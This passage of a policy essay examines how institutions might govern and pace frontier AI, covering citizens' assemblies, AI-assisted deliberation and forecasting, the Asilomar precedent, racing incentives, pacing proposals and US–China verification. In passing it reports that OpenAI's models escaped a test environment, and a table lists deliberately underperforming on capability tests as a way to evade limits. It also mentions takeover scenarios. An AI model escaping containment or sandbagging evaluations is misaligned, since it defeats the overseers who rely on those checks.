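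AI executives already make such judgements for everyone else. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman recently said "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Austin thinks most people would refuse that trade, and cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But pollsters rarely show people the evidence first or ask what else they would give up, whereas the organisers of a citizens' assembly do both.

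### How a citizens' assembly works

Most assemblies follow roughly the same steps:

1. The organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. This is called sortition.
2. The members hear from experts and campaigners who disagree with one another, and question them.
3. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who stop the most confident people from dominating.
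4. They write recommendations and vote on them.
5. The government replies, ideally because it promised to do so beforehand.

DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, cites a count by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, of almost 600 by November 2021.

A larger random group is more likely to include people from small minorities. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random group of 14 has a 49% chance of including none of its members (0.95¹⁴). For a group of 150, the chance is about one in 2,200. A larger group doesn't remove the bias that arises because people choose whether to take part. Organisers can correct for differences in age or education, but less easily for differences in free time or strength of opinion.

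### What governments did with the advice

Denmark was the first country to regularly use ordinary citizens to assess technology. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, ran its first "consensus conference" in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010) describes the method. The board invited 2,000 people, asked those interested to write a letter about themselves and their motives, and chose a panel of 14. The panel spent two weekends preparing questions. At a four-day public conference, experts answered the questions, and the panel then wrote a report and read it aloud to the experts, the audience and the press.

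After the 1987 conference, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme, though it might have made the same decision without the conference. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament, and concluded that the conferences should help them assess technology but not replace their own assessment. According to Participedia, the board held more than 20 conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011. A private foundation then took over its work. The American Congress had closed its own technology office in a similar way.

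Ireland has the best record of turning an assembly's advice into law. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. In 2016 the government asked an assembly of 99 citizens about abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. After five weekends, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

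The 64% and 66% figures are close, although the two groups were answering slightly different questions. Voters have also rejected changes that began in assemblies. In March 2024, 68% voted against an amendment on the family and 74% against one on care, after the government had changed the wording a third assembly recommended.

France gave its assembly a much broader task. In 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests over fuel taxes, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Over nine months they made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass all but three, which he could reject, "without filters" to parliament, a referendum or regulators. The IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* records that he committed to 146 of them. But the climate bill included fewer than half,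 according to the German broadcaster DW.

The consultancy Carbone 4 found that the government had adopted 18 proposals (12%) unchanged and had not adopted 26 at all. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) later reached a more favourable result in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, finding that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in a modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The convention also put on the agenda some ideas that had not been part of the political debate.

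A government can modify a proposal until it has little effect, so an overall adoption rate of 71% may not mean that an assembly had much influence. The Irish question on abortion was easier to keep intact because it could go to voters as a yes-or-no choice. An AI assembly would probably have more influence if it answered one specific question than if it wrote 149 proposals for ministers to choose from.

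### Online consultations and AI

Taiwan tried a faster method in 2014, when civic-minded programmers and the government created vTaiwan, which combines online discussion with public meetings. People using its best-known tool, Polis, submit short statements and vote on other people's, but unlike on a social network, they can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights statements that win support from several groups. In 2015, users discussed how to regulate Uber and agreed on points such as insurance and proper licences for drivers. The government used these points in new rules.

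By vTaiwan's own count, participants had discussed 26 issues by 2018, and about 80% of the discussions led to government action. However, most of the issues concerned the digital economy, and the participants were volunteers rather than a random sample. Officials had no duty to follow the results, and they used vTaiwan much less after 2018.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, helps design citizens' assemblies. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she describes how AI companies have run consultations of their own.

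| Company | Exercise | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Two forums on AI chatbots | More than 1,000 people each time |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Public suggestions for principles to train a model | About 1,000 Americans |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Grants to test ways of consulting the public | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants |

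Meta's exercises used a method similar to deliberative polling, in which researchers survey people before and after they discuss balanced evidence to see whether their views change. Anthropic trained a model on its participants' principles and found it less biased in some areas than the standard model. OpenAI gave one of its grants to vTaiwan and Chatham House, and Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) describe their project.

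In all of these, the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", the principles it trains Claude to follow. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from a few outside experts and the model, but not from the public.

Governments have been less ambitious. During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing AI. By then legislators had already settled the text of the AI Act.

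### Could a global assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global citizens' assembly should decide how fast the most advanced models develop. The assembly would represent the world's population and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and worked on vTaiwan.

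They think the AI race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. All of the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves only when he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead.

Let S be the value to each player of a shared slowdown, R the value of racing, and q the chance that all the others slow down. If slowing down alone is worth nothing, a player should slow down when:

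**q × S > R**

As an invented example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 and racing is worth 4. Slowing down then makes sense for a player only if it thinks the chance that all the others will slow down is above 40%. With five companies and two governments, each player depends on six others. If each of those is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all six do is only 26%, so everyone races. If each is 90% likely, the chance is 53%, so slowing down makes sense. A small increase in trust can therefore change the outcome without any punishment for racing.

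Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators can provide some of the verification, but the companies bring them in and set their own risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to rely on them.

The argument depends on whether companies and countries prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If one of them would rather race while everyone else slows down, more trust in the others makes racing more attractive, because it can be surer of winning. Some American officials seem to have this preference. Austin reports that one at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said "We need to win this SI [super intelligence] race absolutely".

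The assembly would also need a mandate. Landemore suggested in August that the United Nations convene a global assembly, but the United States voted against even a UN scientific panel on AI. Precedents include a Global Assembly of 100 people that met online around the 2021 climate summit. A permanent one began in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others, according to Tech Policy Press. None of those three is home to a frontier developer. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about 17 members would be Chinese and four would be American. That split is fair by population, but it would be hard to persuade the US government to accept it.

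Time is another problem. Landemore herself had written a month earlier that a worldwide in-person process would be best, but that there might not be enough time for one. She proposed starting with an online consultation through the companies' own chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Live online discussions would improve the draft, and local, national and global assemblies would revise it over several years.

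The French convention took nine months in one country and mostly in one language. A global assembly that began in January 2027 and worked as quickly would finish in late September. Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet by some point between March and September. At the rates the UN panel cited, AI could complete software tasks about two and a half to five times as long at the end of those nine months as at the start.

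The assembly's decisions would not be binding. Landemore compares the result of her August plan to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. But American companies design most of the best AI chips, so if the United States refused, it would have to help enforce the chip penalty against itself.

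The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to randomly chosen groups that meet and disband, and too little to lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. An assembly that has disbanded can't punish a politician who ignores it, as voters, parties and unions can. Joss's study of Denmark supports this, since he concluded that public participation is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate.

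An assembly would be better suited to a smaller task, such as deciding in advance how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate, and for what benefits. Values probably change more slowly than models do, so the answer could stay useful for years. Regulators would then apply it to each new model, because an assembly would be too slow. A national government could convene an assembly without waiting for other countries. Congress or the European Commission could promise to respond to its conclusions within a fixed period.

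### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are slow partly because it takes time to find wording that most members can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to help with this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can produce agreement. Tessler and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

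The British participants, 5,734 in all, mostly worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The process had four steps:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model wrote several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the one with the best combined ranking.
3. The participants criticised that statement.
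4. The system used their criticisms to write new versions, and the group chose a final one.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, whereas people who only read one another's opinions did not become less divided. A separate test with a representative sample of about 200 people had similar results.

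Those improvements are modest but real. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. The system also chose statements that people would endorse, without checking whether they were true. A group that shares a false belief could use it to express that belief clearly.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. In the experiment, people wrote to a machine and never had to talk to someone who disagreed with them. This is quicker, but Irish members who heard opposing testimony in person may have learned something that no summary could provide.

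The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been much speculation about how well language models help people deliberate, but few experiments. Governments have begun using such tools anyway. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California, a state programme that uses AI in a public discussion of AI and work. Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

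### Can AI help officials predict and analyse?

Better forecasts could help with the Collingridge dilemma by giving institutions earlier knowledge of a technology's effects. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a forecast probability p, it is:

**(p − outcome)²**

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, reported scores of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026 if they kept improving at the recent rate.

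AI can also help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of their 991 participants a strong language model and others a much weaker one. The forecasts of those with the strong model were roughly a quarter more accurate. But an assistant the researchers had told to be overconfident helped about as much as one with good instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from having to think the question through.

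Most of the questions in these tests have answers within months, so the scores are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters or what AI will do in ten years. Matching good human forecasters may not be enough for those questions. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

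AI tools have a more immediate use in routine analysis. The British government built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In its first live use, in 2025, it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials said its results were nearly identical to theirs. The government estimated that such work takes officials about 75,000 days a year. Reducing that time could shorten the decision stage.

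Saving time on paperwork doesn't always speed up decisions, though. When Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, staff saved time on some writing tasks, but evaluators found no evidence that the department had become more productive.

### Dependence, manipulation and advice nobody can check

A regulator that uses a frontier model to analyse frontier models depends on a company it oversees. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to American federal agencies for $1. A low price helps agencies experiment, but it also makes switching harder once staff have built their work around one product. The supplier can change the model at any time, and might learn what officials are investigating from the questions they ask.

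Landemore's online consultation would have a similar weakness, because AI companies would run the platforms and their models would summarise the public's answers. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent's, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. They also tended to understate the differences between cultures. Using several models to check one another would help, but a handful of companies would still control them.

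Two models can also make the same mistake. If each gives wrong advice 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of questions, but that share could rise to as much as 10% if they learned the same errors from similar data.

Manipulation can also come from outsiders. When American regulators consulted the public on internet rules in 2017, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general. Many were easy to spot because they used the same text, but AI can write millions of comments that all differ. An assembly is harder to flood with fake participants, because organisers choose the members and meet them.

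Members of a citizens' assembly could be vulnerable to a persuasive chatbot. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An assembly that used AI to explain the evidence would therefore need human experts to check the explanations.

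Officials can also accept bad advice because it looks professional. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000. The report cited academic references that did not exist and invented a quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte admitted that it had used AI. An outside academic found the errors because the references were public, but outsiders might never get to check a confidential forecast about a new model.

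Governments can reduce these risks by recording their questions and the model's answers, and by including some questions whose answers they already know. They can also run open-weight models on their own computers, so that no supplier can monitor or alter them. These models lag a few months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for sorting consultation responses but more for judging what a new frontier model can do.

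## Can development be slowed until institutions catch up?

Faster analysis and better forecasts can shorten an institution's delay, L in the growth formula 2^(L/D). Society could also lengthen D, the time a technology takes to double in power. An institution that needs 36 months to respond faces a 16-fold increase in power if D is 9 months, but only a fourfold increase if D is 18. People who want to slow AI often cite the biologists who slowed their own field in the 1970s while they worked out rules for it.

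### How biologists paused their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

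By 1973 the techniques had become much easier, and worried scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

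The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and about 140 people attended, most of them biologists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a weakened strain of bacteria that would die outside it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new rules. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill, which apparently helped persuade the doubters.

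NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. They set four levels of physical containment and banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them. Some cities added their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier work until a board of local residents had studied it, then allowed it with extra safeguards.

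Researchers also used the time to test whether the risks they feared were real. In 1979 an NIH team reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH had begun to relax its guidelines that January, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to low levels of containment.

In the race to make human insulin, the rules hindered one team and left a loophole for another. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiments to a British military laboratory that had the strictest containment. Genentech, a new company, won the race. It built the gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells, and the guidelines didn't cover synthetic DNA.

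| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can do the work | Yes, mostly specialist laboratories | Partly: about five leading American developers, with Chinese ones some months behind |
| Someone can penalise those who carry on | Yes, NIH could cut off grants | No funder has similar power |
| Stopping costs little money | Yes, there was almost no industry | No, leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more |
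| The risky work is easy to define | Yes, two kinds of experiment | No, the same training improves harmless and dangerous abilities |
| Containment is reliable | Fairly | No, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July |

Berg wrote in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar would be harder to hold in modern genetics, because so many scientists now worked for companies. Asilomar also did nothing about rivalry between states. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda, and Soviet biologists attended while their government was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

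The story shows that scientists can pause experiments for a few months, set conditions for resuming and loosen those conditions as evidence arrives. It doesn't prove that the pause prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg's group had feared.

### Why each developer races

A biologist who paused in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival. An AI company risks losing its market. This invented table gives the value of each outcome to developer A, then to developer B:

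| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, though they would each get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin described. He also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will build it.

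Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose an inspector has a chance v of catching a cheat early enough for the other developer to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. If v is 80%, a developer that secretly races while the other slows down can expect 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. The developer that keeps its word while the other cheats can expect 1.8 instead of 1.

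| With 80% detection | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| **A races** | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the better choice for a developer that expects the other to race, because 2 is more than 1.8. So verification turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang described, in which trust matters. If q is A's estimate of the chance that B will slow down, A should slow down when:

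**q > (1 − v) ÷ v**

If inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting cheating, A needs to be only 25% confident in B. If the chance is 60%, A must be 67% confident, and at 50% or below no amount of confidence is enough. Speed matters as much as accuracy, because discovering the cheating a year late does not protect anyone's position.

### Ways to limit the pace

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for tools to pace the frontier but did not say what the tools should be. A week later the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, suggested some. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. It describes its proposals, which took "the better part of a week" to write, as tentative.

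The simplest way to slow development is a temporary pause on improving models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. A looser version would require at least 70% of computing to go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't have to judge whether a project was about safety, because few companies would want to publish work that helped their competitors.

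A different limit applies to AI systems that do AI research. Companies could let a model help build new ones only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also give people more time to find a model's faults before it could pass them on to its successor.

The "speed limits" in Amodei's November essay are much looser. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is about a twentieth of what the AI Futures Project suggested, so it may do more to show that a company can follow such a rule than to slow development.

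The most ambitious proposal would cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors decide whether a company is below the cap. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if governments could run it well. But a 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would call safe.

Their colleague Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a similar idea, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before using it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak arguments. Westover also compares the method to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse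 than the driver thinks.

The SAFE AI Act draft is the first bill in Congress to address the pace of development directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But the clause wouldn't require CAISI to act, and if it did, the agency would have to choose the numbers and defend them against companies that know far more than it does.

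| Limit | What to measure | Who would measure it | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, or minimum shares for customers and safety | Computing spent on each use | Auditors inside the company | Mislabel work, or use computing that auditors don't know about |
| Older models only for AI research | When each model finished training, and what staff use it for | Auditors inside the company | Have another company do the research |
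| Risk ceiling | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Independent risk assessors | Rely on optimistic assumptions |
| Growth in capabilities | Test scores over time | CAISI or approved testers | Make a model do worse on the tests |
| Human oversight | Which decisions people make, and whether they understand them | Government evaluators | Have staff approve whatever the AI suggests |

A limit on capability growth comes closest to what the public cares about. CAISI might, for example, allow the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double once a year instead of every four to seven months. But a company can tell before building a model whether it will exceed a limit only if the limit is based on computing, as the EU's threshold is.

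"Meaningful" oversight would need a definition. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) offers a possible starting point. It recommends that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does much of the work. An evaluator could check this by asking staff to explain a recent change without help from the model that made it.

### What a computing limit would achieve

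The AI Futures Project worked out the accounting in more detail in November. Under the plan in Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, companies would:

1. log every job on their chips, with its user, its purpose and the hours it took;
2. classify each job according to whether it makes models more capable, using AI and human reviewers;
3. publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

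The classification is the weak point, and Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capabilities research precisely. They would count any job that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

One estimate is that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. The estimate is rough, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The company in the example uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, so the cap would remove about three-quarters of its research computing. If its total computing then grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, 15% of the larger total would equal the original amount after about 15 months. Regulators would have to lower the cap to keep slowing research after that.

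More efficient methods would shorten the delay created by a cap on computing. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that DeepSeek's efficient reasoning model encouraged people who think limits on hardware can't hold back AI. DeepSeek might have done better still with more chips, so its success doesn't show that hardware is unimportant. But regulators would still need to track capabilities as well as computing, and adjust the cap when the two diverge.

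The other open question is when to start slowing development. IFP, an American think tank, proposes an if-then approach. The government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company would have an incentive to move computing and staff to other work, such as new applications, only if it crossed a threshold. This avoids a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, but it depends on noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold. METR thinks that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's own early warning line.

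### Could the United States and China agree?

A limit that applied only in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. President Trump and President Xi took a first step toward cooperation in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They set up a hotline for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

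The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

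American and Chinese positions conflict most obviously over chips. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, treats such controls as an obstacle to cooperation. Most of its contributors work for Chinese institutions, and they want a system centred on the United Nations. Export controls don't rule out a deal, though. The Soviet Union and the United States restricted trade with each other throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties.

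Either country would want proof that the other was complying. Some of that proof is already within reach:

- *Finding large data centres* is fairly easy, because satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.
- *Locating a chip* is possible if it answers a coded message. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia built optional location software in 2025.
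- *Counting chips* requires sales records and visits. Records alone are unreliable. At congressional hearings in December, Hashim and colleagues report, members questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the diversion of chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.
- *Checking what chips are doing* is the hardest part, and no country has tried it on another's data centres.

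In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for the last task. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would take records from a random sample of chips and check them against the log, partly by repeating short stretches of training. If 1% of the chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and each country would worry that the other was using inspections to steal its models.

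Nuclear inspection gives some reason to think that limits on AI development could be verified. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. AI inspectors would need a similar target, such as an amount of computing they must be able to detect within a set number of days.

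The agency's worst failure came before the 1991 Gulf War, when it inspected the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments later agreed on stronger inspection powers, but these apply only in countries that accept them.

AI would be harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in hours, which is impossible with plutonium. A kilogram of plutonium is also as dangerous now as it was in 1987, while each improvement in method lets the same AI chips do more. Most of these chips have ordinary commercial uses, so a treaty couldn't just ban them. Negotiators could start with what they can check from a distance, as they did with the 1963 test ban. That probably means the largest data centres, where work would be hardest to hide.

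### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI would lead to more deaths if it delayed cures. Suppose a year's delay led to 5 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. But almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile if we assume it slightly reduces the risk of extinction, so supporters have to show that the delay would really reduce the risk. They can also reduce the harm by moving computing power to customers, so that hospitals and scientists get more use from existing models. The economic cost could still be large, since Martin cites a projection that AI investment may account for as much as 2.5% of US GDP next year.

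A slowdown could also let a rival take the lead. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for it, and fears authoritarian governments would use it for repression. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and might steal American methods. They are probably partly right, but nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American work. Lifland (2026) acknowledges in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a slowdown of several years would need China's agreement, because the best Chinese models are only months behind. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, then resume as slowly as possible if talks failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

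Even a successful pause might end in a sudden jump. If the world's AI computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a company that stopped training for two years could resume with about 11 times as much computing. It might then skip the intermediate models that would have revealed new dangers. Regulators could prevent this by raising the limit in steps, with tests after each one. A limit on the rate of growth, like the one in the SAFE draft, prevents such a jump better than a pause with a fixed end date.

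The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever sets the limit could exempt the military or a favoured company. Officials restricted models in secret last summer, which doesn't inspire much confidence. Limiting only the release of models would make matters worse, because companies and governments could go on using powerful models that nobody else had. Lifland and colleagues concede that their risk ceiling is especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk estimates are subjective. Simple limits that apply to every large developer, with published figures, leave less room for favouritism. A race also risks concentrating power, since the winner might gain more of it than any regulator would have.

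### Speeding up protection first

A government that can't slow a dangerous technology may be able to develop defences against it sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later broadened the idea, arguing that society's wisdom and understanding of risk should advance faster than its technological power.

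The ozone treaty is partly an example of how protective technologies help, because substitutes let governments ban CFCs sooner and at less cost. For AI, these technologies include tools that find and repair software flaws, better tests for hidden goals, and air filters or vaccines to limit a man-made pandemic. Trump's June order applies the same principle by giving trusted partners early access to a model that is good at hacking.

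This approach needs no treaty, and better defences are useful even if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. But many tools help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds flaws for a browser's makers can also find them for a thief, and whoever gets it first has the advantage. Defences also have to reach people in time, and the repairs in the Firefox test had not. Inventing defences faster does little for a hospital that takes months to install them.

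Speeding up work on defences is a less convincing alternative to slowing development when the risk is loss of control. A defence that works against today's models may fail against a much more capable one. Researchers would therefore need some assurance that their methods were improving faster than the models, which is a reason to slow model development.

### What to do with the time

Larsen and Dean expect their year-long slowdown to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to build something more durable. A year is also shorter than the 18 months that most of the SAFE draft would need after becoming law. Institutions would therefore have to start work before the slowdown began, and the companies could start keeping the computing logs now.

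CAISI would need to hire evaluators and place them inside companies during the first few months, because every later decision depends on what they find. It would also need to choose a measure of capability and test it on existing models, so that disputes about the method could emerge before a company broke the limit. Meanwhile, American and Chinese inspectors could practise at one data centre in each country. Even a failed trial would show which information each side refused to share.

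Congress or a citizens' assembly would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The law should then state what evidence would loosen the limit, what would tighten it, and who decides when the evidence is unclear. Berg's letter did something similar by planning work for the pause from the start. It asked NIH to write the guidelines and called for a meeting early the following year. The 2023 letter asked AI companies to agree on shared safety protocols within six months, but it didn't say who would bring them together.
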